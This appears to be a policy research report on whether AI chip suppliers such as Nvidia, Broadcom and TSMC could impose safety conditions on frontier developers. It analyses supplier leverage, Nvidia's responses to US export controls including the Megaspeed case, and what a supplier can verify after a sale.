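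The rest of the market is growing quickly too. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held, the five designers shipped about 9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, and Google's share was about 22 percent, almost the same as at the end of 2025. Google may be keeping pace with Nvidia rather than catching up, though one quarter is weak evidence.

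### Which chips the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes the chips behind most of those estimates. The last column lists sources that developers were only starting to use then, or have added or ordered since.

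| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | Main chips | Newer sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Nvidia | Its own chip, built with Broadcom; AMD; Cerebras |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google TPUs, some Nvidia | Newer TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon Trainium2 (about half), Google TPUs, Nvidia | More TPUs; capacity rented from SpaceX and CoreWeave |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Nvidia, some AMD | More AMD; a custom chip built with Broadcom |
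| xAI (now owned by SpaceX) | 0.62 million | Nvidia | None of comparable size |

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain, because outsiders have to guess how much of each parent company's computing power goes to frontier AI. DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. At the end of 2025, Google as a whole owned TPUs equivalent to about 3.7 million H100s and Nvidia chips equivalent to another 1.2 million, so it could lose Nvidia as a supplier and still have one of the world's largest fleets. AMD supplied about a fifth of Meta's fleet.

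The mix of chips has widened during 2026. In September Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were all increasing (Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*). Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists commitments by OpenAI and Meta to take 6 gigawatts of AMD chips each, while OpenAI's fleet drew only 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. But most of that AMD capacity will take years to arrive, and until then OpenAI still depends mainly on Nvidia.

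### What ties a buyer to Nvidia

Developers have spent years writing code for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and new engineers usually learn on it. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia will account for about 91 percent of AI chip mentions in open research this year. A start-up with ten engineers would have great trouble leaving CUDA, but frontier developers have the resources to rewrite their software, and Anthropic already runs its models on three families of chips.

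Networking also ties buyers to Nvidia. Its NVL72 rack links 72 processors closely enough to work almost as one, and a training run connects many such racks. A developer can't simply replace a fifth of the Nvidia chips in a cluster with AMD chips. It has to fill a new data centre, or a separate part of one, with AMD chips. A developer about to open a new site is therefore in a much better position to refuse Nvidia's terms than one that has just filled its most recent one.

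Delivery dates can also limit how quickly a developer switches suppliers. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and large buyers commit years ahead. Anthropic agreed in the spring to take about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, but only from 2027 (City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*). Installing the chips can also be a bottleneck. Tan told analysts that Broadcom could "ship significantly more" but worried about whether customers would be able to install the chips on time (Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*). A developer that left Nvidia quickly might get other chips before it had a building with enough power to run them.

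Nvidia has also been strengthening its position in inference, where rivals had hoped to do best because a finished model is easier to move to new hardware than a training programme. It absorbed most of the chip start-up Groq in a $20 billion deal. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes its dominance as spreading from training into inference.

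Price is the main reason for buyers to move away from Nvidia. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44 percent less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, with similar rated speed. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* argues that this advantage is so large that buyers benefit before they use any TPUs. The likely reason is that they can threaten to switch to TPUs when negotiating prices with Nvidia. They could use the same threat to get a safety condition removed.

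Google has made that threat more believable by selling TPUs as well as renting them out. The Primer Desk reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, has signed agreements to supply TPU systems for customers' own data centres, with most of the revenue due in 2027.

### A safety condition as a price rise

A safety condition costs the buyer money and time, so its effect on a purchase resembles a price increase. Suppose the next-best chip would cost a developer 20 percent more than Nvidia's for the same work. The developer will put up with a condition that costs it less than about 20 percent of what it spends on Nvidia chips, and it will leave if the condition costs more. In general:

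*largest yearly burden a buyer will accept = yearly spending with the supplier × extra cost of the next-best chip + yearly share of the one-off cost of switching*

The one-off cost covers work such as rewriting software. If it were $1 billion spread over four years, it would add $250 million a year to the limit.

The burden depends on the condition. Publishing a safety framework and hosting outside evaluators might cost a large developer $50 million a year. But if a new model were expected to bring in $12 billion in its first year, each month of delay while waiting for evaluators would cost about $1 billion in revenue. The table applies these invented but plausible figures to a developer that spends $20 billion a year with one supplier, and leaves out the one-off cost.

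| Extra cost of the next-best chip | Largest burden accepted | Testing without delay ($50 million) | Two one-month delays a year ($2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | $8 billion | Stays | Stays |
| 20 percent | $4 billion | Stays | Stays |
| 10 percent | $2 billion | Stays | Could go either way |
| 5 percent | $1 billion | Stays | Leaves |
| None | Nothing beyond the one-off cost | Probably stays | Leaves |

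As rival chips improve, a supplier first loses the ability to impose the conditions that burden developers most. When its chips are only 5 percent better than its rivals', it can still require paperwork and access, but not long pauses. Unfortunately, conditions that can delay a release are the most likely to stop a dangerous one.

The real gap is hard to estimate. By SemiAnalysis's figures, it is already negative for Google, which can use TPUs without paying a cloud provider's margin. Anthropic's spending also suggests that the alternatives can be cheap. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, compared with OpenAI's $16.3 billion, yet an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's at the end of the year. Epoch gives cheaper chips as one possible explanation, but Anthropic may also have added most of its capacity late in the year.

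In 2026, Anthropic turned to CoreWeave and SpaceX, which both run mainly on Nvidia chips. It would have had little reason to do so if TPUs and Trainium had been cheaper and freely available. For a developer that needs more computing power this year, the next-best chip is often one it can't get in time. That makes the effective gap between Nvidia's chips and the alternatives much larger than any price comparison suggests, and it gives Nvidia more room to impose conditions while the shortage lasts.

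A supplier can also raise the limit by cutting its price. A 5 percent discount for developers that accept the condition would give the $20 billion buyer $1 billion a year to offset the burden, and Nvidia's margins are high enough to cover the discount. But Nvidia would then be paying for the safety benefit, which it has shown no sign of wanting to do.

### The buyers with the most alternatives

Under the formula, a supplier has less power over a developer that also buys chips elsewhere, even though a duty to test each model applies to the whole company. At a 20 percent gap, a developer that buys all $20 billion of its chips from Nvidia would accept a burden of up to $4 billion. If it bought only $5 billion of them from Nvidia, it would accept up to $1 billion, because it could escape the duty by replacing a quarter of its supply.

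Frontier developers are the main target of a safety condition, and most of them are in or approaching the second position. Google has its own chips. Anthropic could lose its Nvidia chips and still have most of its fleet. OpenAI and Meta still depend heavily on Nvidia but have ordered enough from AMD and Broadcom to reduce that dependence within a few years. Start-ups, universities and ordinary businesses have the weakest alternatives, but the illustrative clause exempts them.

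xAI is the clearest exception, since it trains frontier models almost entirely on Nvidia chips. But SpaceX has been renting some of its computing power to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. If Nvidia delayed its next delivery, SpaceX could take that capacity back as its rental contracts allowed, and xAI might not feel the shortage for some time.

The large cloud companies have bargaining power because of their size as well as their alternatives. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that they also provided about half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips between 2023 and 2025. A supplier has to bargain with customers this large, and each of them could object to a condition on behalf of all the developers that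 rent its computing power.

They also own many chips that frontier developers don't use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. Google and Meta used part of the rest for their own frontier models, but millions remained. A developer that Nvidia refused to supply could try to rent some of them.

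A supplier's refusal to sell would still hurt a developer that could not get new chips elsewhere. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5 times a year, a developer that adds none will lose half its share in about nine months. A developer might survive one missed delivery but would probably fall well behind after two years without new chips.

As developers move away from Nvidia, some of Nvidia's power passes to Broadcom, which now supplies chips for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* reports that, under Broadcom's deal with Google and Anthropic, Anthropic can use the additional TPU capacity only if its business continues to perform well. This term protects the suppliers against a customer that can't pay, but it also shows that a frontier developer will accept an ongoing condition on its performance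 in return for scarce chips. A safety term could take a similar form.

### TSMC's stronger but less precise position

A developer that switches chip designers still depends on TSMC. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use processors made on TSMC's 3- or 5-nanometre production lines, and virtually all high-end AI chips also go through its CoWoS packaging. Epoch puts TSMC's share of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below at about 90 percent, with a range of 85 to 95 percent.

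TSMC has far more room to raise prices than Nvidia does. Epoch estimates that a finished wafer from the production line for Nvidia's Blackwell chips costs about $18,500 and yields dozens of processor dies, so each die costs a few hundred dollars. A Blackwell chip contains two dies and sells for $30,000 or more. TSMC could double its price with little effect on Nvidia, whereas losing TSMC would leave Nvidia with almost nothing to sell. Moving to another foundry means redesigning the chip for a different production process, which usually takes more than a year.

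A chip designer would therefore tolerate a heavy burden before leaving TSMC, but TSMC can't normally hold back only the chips meant for one developer. If it tried to penalise Anthropic by halting TPU production, for example, it would also cut off the supply to Google's search engine and thousands of cloud customers.

Custom chips may partly solve the problem of targeting a single developer. A general-purpose Nvidia chip could go to any developer, but a chip that Broadcom builds for OpenAI will go to OpenAI, so its foundry could delay that chip without delaying anyone else's. Developers that design their own chips to rely less on Nvidia therefore become easier for a foundry to target.

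TSMC would still have strong reasons not to use its market power. A few designers, led by Nvidia and Apple, place a large part of its orders, and a threat against one of them would worry the others. These customers couldn't leave immediately, but they could pay for a rival's next factory.

Politics would probably restrain TSMC even more. Taiwan relies on the United States for most of its weapons, and in March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. If TSMC refused to make chips for an American developer on safety grounds, many in Washington would think a foreign company was deciding which Americans may build AI. An administration that punished Anthropic for limiting how the Pentagon could use its models would be unlikely to accept such a refusal from a foundry. TSMC could apply a safety condition much more easily if the US government had asked for it.

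Samsung and Intel are the obvious alternatives for a customer that TSMC refuses. Samsung agreed in July 2025 to make AI chips for Tesla in Texas, in a deal worth about $16.5 billion, and the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel the following month. Either company could eventually make a chip for one refused developer, and the government's stake would give it a financial reason to want Intel to get the order. Neither could soon replace TSMC for the whole industry, because all other foundries together have only about a tenth of the advanced capacity. TSMC therefore has less power over a single determined customer with government support than over the industry as a whole.

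### Memory makers and ASML

Epoch estimates that the market for high-bandwidth memory grew from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If SK Hynix, Micron or Samsung refused to supply a chip designer, the refusal would hurt during a shortage, but the designer could turn to the other two. Memory makers are also no closer to the final user than TSMC is.

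ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on advanced chips. Foundries can't make leading-edge chips without them, so judged by pricing alone, ASML has more power than any other supplier. But because each machine runs for many years and makes chips for phones, cars and every AI developer, ASML has no practical way to penalise a single careless developer. It can help keep a whole country from making advanced chips, as it has with China under Dutch export rules.

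### Huawei, SMIC and the Chinese developers

Chinese developers are the main group that could do without all these suppliers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Since then, American restrictions and Chinese official disapproval have pushed developers towards chips from Huawei (the Ascend line) and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. Companies also use older stocks of Nvidia chips and rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, secwatch.observer reports.

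SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes Huawei's Ascend processors without ASML's most advanced machines. That keeps the supply chain largely outside TSMC's control, but it also makes the chips slower and harder to produce in quantity. Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, less than a twentieth of what Nvidia shipped. At that rate, Huawei would need more than three years to match the computing power OpenAI was already using, and it has many Chinese customers to serve.

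Two findings from late 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that China has far less AI computing power than the United States. China has received about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including the chips it makes itself, compared with 72 percent for the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest.

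A Chinese developer can work without Western suppliers' chips, though at a considerably smaller scale. Nvidia still has little influence over such a developer's safety practices, because it can't threaten to withhold chips it already isn't selling. It could impose conditions on Chinese developers only when they rent its chips in foreign data centres, and only if the owners of those data centres enforced the conditions.

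For now, Huawei matters less as an alternative for developers outside China. A developer in the Gulf or South-East Asia that Nvidia had refused might ask Huawei for chips, but Chinese buyers would be served first, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could breach US export rules. If Huawei's production grew enough to leave a surplus for export, it would compete with Nvidia and have no reason to copy Nvidia's safety conditions. The Chinese government might be glad to see Huawei win the customers those conditions drove away.

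## How chipmakers have responded to export restrictions

Since 2022, the US government has repeatedly ordered chip designers to turn away buyers. The orders concerned China, not AI safety, but they are the best evidence of how chipmakers behave when asked to refuse a sale. Nvidia and AMD say they comply with the rules. They have also designed chips to fall just under the limits and lobbied against stricter ones, and Nvidia denied for much of 2025 that its chips were being diverted to China.

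### A new chip for each new limit

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100, its best AI chips, in China. AMD got a similar order for its MI250. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose about $400 million of sales in one quarter. In October BIS issued a general rule covering chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Link speed mattered because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together.

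By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so the rule did not cover it. The H800, a similarly modified version of the H100, followed in March 2023. DeepSeek's engineers later worked around the H800's slower links when they trained V3.

In July 2023 the chief executives of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm met senior officials in Washington, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American trade group for chip companies, publicly urged the government to hold off on further restrictions. BIS tightened the rules anyway three months later. It stopped testing for link speed and instead limited total processing performance (TPP) and performance relative to chip size. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip with its ratio of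 performance to size.

| US rule | What Nvidia sold in China under it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: limit on fast chips with fast links | A800 and H800, with slower links | BIS restricted both in October 2023 |
| October 2023: limits on TPP and performance for size | H20, with a lower TPP | The government required a licence from April 2025 |
| August 2025: licences for the H20, in return for 15 percent of the revenue | H20, in small quantities | Chinese officials discouraged purchases |
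| January 2026: case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200, in small quantities | Nvidia had stopped these sales by December 2026 |

In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit so that Chinese customers could still use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence for another 16 months.

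AMD tried the same approach with less success. In early 2024 officials reportedly told the company that a chip it had tailored for China was still too powerful to sell without a licence. AMD sold another, the MI308, to Chinese buyers until April 2025, when the government began requiring licences for both it and the H20. The company expected charges of up to $800 million as a result.

Redesigning a chip to meet a limit is legal, and anyone who sets a numerical limit, whether in an export rule or a safety condition, should expect companies to sell whatever falls below it. Under the illustrative sales clause, for example, a supplier that wanted to avoid awkward questions could offer a customer 9,900 chips, just below the threshold.

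### Nvidia's reasons for opposing the rules

Nvidia argues that many of these restrictions hurt the United States more than China. China used to provide 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and the company says that losing such a market leaves it less to spend on research. It also warns that the rules strengthen its competitors, because a Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which then gains revenue and experience. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called export controls "a failure" and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years.

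Nvidia's broadest reason for opposing export restrictions is that it wants American technology to spread. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology. He would rather have Chinese developers depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, than build a separate system that other countries might adopt.

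The first reason looks weaker now. Nvidia's annual revenue grew eightfold between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2026, even as it lost most of its Chinese AI business, and it has plenty of money for research. The second is stronger, since the restrictions did give Huawei customers, though Huawei still ships far fewer chips than Nvidia. Evidence on the third is mixed. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that allowing more advanced American chips into China did not appear to be changing Beijing's drive to replace them. Nvidia could reply that the earlier bans caused that drive, but this can't be checked because we can't observe what Beijing would have done since 2022 without them.

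### The AI Diffusion Rule and the GAIN AI Act

President Biden's administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office, extending controls on AI chips to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy fairly freely, while most other countries faced caps on chip imports. Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and praised the policies of Donald Trump's first term. The Semiconductor Industry Association said it was "deeply disappointed" that the government was rushing out such a large change without meaningful input from industry. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, days before the compliance deadline.

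Nvidia next opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority. The company said it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill tried to solve "a problem that does not exist". Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's largest customers, reportedly backed the bill, which could have given them earlier access to scarce chips. Negotiators dropped the measure from the annual defence bill in December 2025.

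Jim Banks, the Republican senator who sponsored the bill, still resents Nvidia's campaign against it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him telling Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. If Banks's figure is right, the campaign cost Nvidia less than nine minutes of operating income at the rate it earned in the quarter to October 2026. A company this profitable can easily afford to oppose a rule, even when it is unlikely to succeed.

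Nvidia has other ways to win goodwill in Washington. Huang confirmed to senators that the company donated $25 million to President Trump's planned White House ballroom. According to The Straits Times, the gift came a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales to China. The timing has drawn suspicion but does not establish that the donation led to the decision.

### Permission to sell the H200 in China

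Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and BIS published the terms on 13 January 2026. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it is about six times as powerful as the H20. They also cite an estimate that Chinese buyers could obtain just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year.

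An exporter must certify that its sales will not materially delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from American users. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments for use in the United States. The exporter must also identify the customer's downstream users, including anyone who would use the chips remotely, and restrict resale. The chips must be inspected in the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, which also allows the government to collect a 25 percent tariff.

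The first of these terms closely resembles the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have put American customers first. A month after Congress dropped the bill, the government made a similar promise one of the conditions for granting Nvidia a licence, which the company obtained in February. Nvidia also accepted customer checks considerably more intrusive than a duty to publish a safety framework. It evidently does not object to policing buyers in principle, at least when doing so opens a market that would otherwise be closed.

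It is unclear whether the policing would have worked. Tang and Tran point out that a customer can move chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company, and that American officials have little power to check inside China. Few chips went through the system. Beijing told companies to avoid foreign chips unless they strictly needed them, and in some cases reportedly made approval depend on buying Chinese chips as well. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 under licence, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue.

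### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would not have taken any lawful customer away from Nvidia, and its location checks could be facility inspections, statements from companies, or signals from the chips. The industry still opposed it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's representatives had reportedly told Bill Foster in private that tracking was feasible.

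A trade group represents many companies, some of which might find tracking harder than Nvidia would. But a former congressional staff member who dealt with Nvidia for several months described it as the biggest opponent of both this bill and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) also reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, another group to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the measures, arguing that they could hurt American competitiveness and complicate export policy.

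Even so, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously, and in July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two companies were still asking the White House in late September to remove or soften the provisions on China.

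On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include all three measures in the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Congress had not yet voted on the final defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

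### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed rented out computing power in South-East Asia. It has reportedly acquired between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 graphics processors (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026)). American investigators suspect that some of those chips went to China.

A joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gives a chronology of the Megaspeed case. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

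Questioned by Senator Mike Rounds at a hearing, Huang instead attributed the decision to Nvidia's own inspections and to boxes that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to show Nvidia's staff (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Newsweek). The two accounts are compatible, since Nvidia may have inspected the boxes more carefully after hearing from investigators. But the order of events suggests that Nvidia's vigilance was not the only reason for the cut-off.

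Nvidia's later statements are more troubling. In mid-November 2025, five months after the date it now gives for the ban, the company told Bloomberg that its stock checks had found all the hardware where it should be, and that the US government had told it, in answer to its question, that it didn't need to cut off Megaspeed. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares these statements with later reporting. Around August 2026, according to a person familiar with the call, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped dealing with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around one of its executives, a different reason from the unopened boxes.

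Megaspeed also seems to have kept receiving chips after Nvidia's ban stopped direct sales to it. Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. An Nvidia spokesman has said that Commerce allowed the company to send parts and replacements after the ban, but this was a large batch of recent chips. They may have come from a server maker that already had them or that was not covered by Nvidia's ban.

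Nvidia also had poor information about its customer. Bloomberg reported that the figure Nvidia gave officials for chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026.

Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing. No charges were public on 1 December 2026 (Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026)), and Megaspeed was not on Commerce's trade blacklist on 10 November (EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026)). Nvidia had therefore put Megaspeed on its own list well over a year before any public listing by the government. Nvidia's critics rarely mention this, but it is the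 best evidence in the case that a supplier can act before the law requires it to.

The New York Times, however, reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Teter intervened (Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). Much of that account relies on unnamed officials. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and the joint statement describes the Justice Department's role as the next step after a successful inspection. If Nvidia did try to slow the inquiry, it was resisting enforcement against a customer it had already decided not to supply.

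Nvidia responded to US export restrictions by designing less capable chips for China. After the October 2022 controls blocked sales of the A100 and H100, it sold the A800 and H800, which had slower chip-to-chip connections. The US restricted those chips too in October 2023, and Nvidia developed the H20 to comply with the new limits. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it would need a license to export the H20 to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations.

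### Huang's testimony to the Senate

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours two days earlier. In May 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and that month an Nvidia spokesman dismissed Anthropic's warnings about smuggling as "tall tales". The company held to this position until the Justice Department brought smuggling charges later that year. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips.

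Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying about diversion. "It was not a lie," he replied, explaining that he had believed Megaspeed was not sending chips to China. In his written statement, he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them. A supplier could meet that standard by checking less carefully, because it would then have less reason to believe its customers were diverting chips.

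Banks told CNN that there was a "good chance" Huang had lied to the committee (Parks (2026), in *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate*). Scott was more measured but asked whether the country could trust such companies without "perpetual oversight" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang partly conceded the point in his written statement, where he described smuggling as too complex for any one company to stop and called for industry and government to work together. He explained Nvidia's earlier attitude by saying that he had concentrated on engineering and growth and had not seen the company's "place in geopolitics" clearly enough until recently.

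### The compliance programme of 30 November

Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced a broader compliance programme. The company is looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board and oversee export controls. Its chief security officer will report directly to Huang, as will a new vice president for global intelligence, whose team includes people with government experience. The board had already created a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

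Under the programme, Nvidia will also require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence location tool, which had been optional, and will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia said it was applying Commerce's new rule on remote access to chips worldwide and supported legislation to give that rule a firmer legal basis. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the government's first policy response to the scandal.

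Nvidia's tone has changed sharply since 2025, when it attacked the Diffusion Rule as the product of "doomer science fiction" and told Congress that any control able to disable a chip was a security flaw. It now says it has "confidence in Congress" to decide, with the administration, which chips can go to countries of concern and in what quantities. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg called the overhaul a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia also says it has always supported giving American and allied customers first access to its best chips. At the hearing, Banks, who remembered the fight over the GAIN AI Act, asked Huang how he could now support it.

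Nvidia could answer that it objected to writing this priority into law, not to the priority itself. It also gives up much less by taking its new position now than it would have in 2022, because it is giving up the right to argue over a market that it has mostly lost and that Congress was likely to restrict anyway.

The new positions could still matter, because a compliance chief with direct access to the board can raise problems that a sales team would prefer to ignore. Nvidia will also find it awkward to make location checks optional again. But the pressure behind these changes may ease. During the hearing, Trump posted that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that if it found nothing important, Huang should be free to continue his work (PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026)).

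### Would chipmakers resist a safety condition in the same way?

Nvidia can cut off a customer, even one that has bought billions of dollars' worth of its products, and its 2025 vetting of Asian buyers showed that it can do so on a large scale. But its stricter measures have usually followed pressure. It banned Megaspeed within weeks of a request for records, and it introduced mandatory location checks just before congressional questioning. The original, optional version of Fleet Intelligence is a partial exception, since no law required it.

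One objection is that a company's opposition to a trade restriction is weak evidence of how it would respond to a safety condition. An export ban closes a market, whereas a safety condition lets the sale go ahead if the buyer tests its models. Nvidia's main arguments against export controls are also much weaker when the customer is an American developer, because asking that developer to give an evaluator access would not give Huawei the Chinese market or stop CUDA from spreading. And a company could sincerely oppose export restrictions on China while supporting careful development at home.

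This is a good reason not to treat the campaigns against the Diffusion Rule or the AI Overwatch Act as direct evidence. The Diffusion Rule's security standards for large data centres abroad and for storing the most powerful models were close to a safety condition. But Nvidia attacked the rule as a whole, so its reaction is weak evidence of how it would have treated those standards alone.

The Chip Security Act is a better comparison for a safety condition because it proposed a check rather than a ban. Nvidia reportedly opposed it while admitting in private that it could comply. This may be partly because a tracking law would have fed Chinese suspicions about backdoors. A safety condition for American developers would not have that problem, but it would apply to customers who bring in far more revenue than China does now, so Nvidia would have a stronger commercial reason to resist it.

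The H200 licence is the most hopeful precedent for safety conditions. Nvidia accepted limits on its sales and intrusive questions about its buyers because it could not legally make the sales otherwise. A government could attach a safety condition to an export licence in the same way, and Nvidia would probably accept it if the market were worth having. The US government could not do this for sales within the United States, where Nvidia needs no export licence and many of the leading frontier developers have their data centres.

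## What a chip supplier can see and do after the sale

A safety condition on chips sold within the United States would therefore have to rest on a contract, which a supplier can enforce only if it finds out when the buyer has broken it. Nvidia can learn a fair amount about chips it has sold, including roughly where they are, how heavily they are used and whether someone has altered their firmware, but very little about how carefully their owner develops the models that run on them.

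### Evidence for each duty

The evidence for the threshold and the three duties in the illustrative sales clause is in different hands.

| Term of the clause | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 chips, counting affiliates | Orders and ownership records | The supplier, server makers, company registries |
| Publish a safety framework | The published document | Everyone |
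| Admit an outside evaluator before each major release | Dates of the evaluation and the release, and what the evaluator could see | The developer and the evaluator |
| Report serious incidents | Internal logs, staff messages, sometimes victims' accounts | The developer, until someone talks |

Even counting chips is difficult, because so many are sold through server makers. Nvidia's reported undercount in the Megaspeed case was five times the clause's threshold. The safety framework is easy to check for, since anyone can look on the developer's website.

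The supplier needs the evaluator's help to check the evaluation. The contract could require a signed statement from the evaluator, sent to the supplier before release, that names the model, the dates and the access the evaluator had. If a model came out before the statement arrived, the supplier would know of the breach the same day. But it would not know whether the developer had withheld something from the evaluator, and the clause as written does not cover a model that the developer uses internally for months without releasing.

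Failures to report incidents are the hardest for a supplier to detect, because it cannot notice that a report is missing if it never heard about the incident. Incident reports under California's SB 53 go to the state, which does not have to publish them, so a supplier is left to learn of incidents through leaks, lawsuits and whistleblowers.

Suppose being sent to the back of the queue costs a developer $1 billion, and admitting an incident costs it $200 million in lost business. If the supplier discovers one in ten concealed incidents, the expected cost of concealing one is $100 million, so a developer that cares only about money will keep quiet. The supplier would have to discover more than one in five for admitting an incident to be cheaper.

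### What Fleet Intelligence reports

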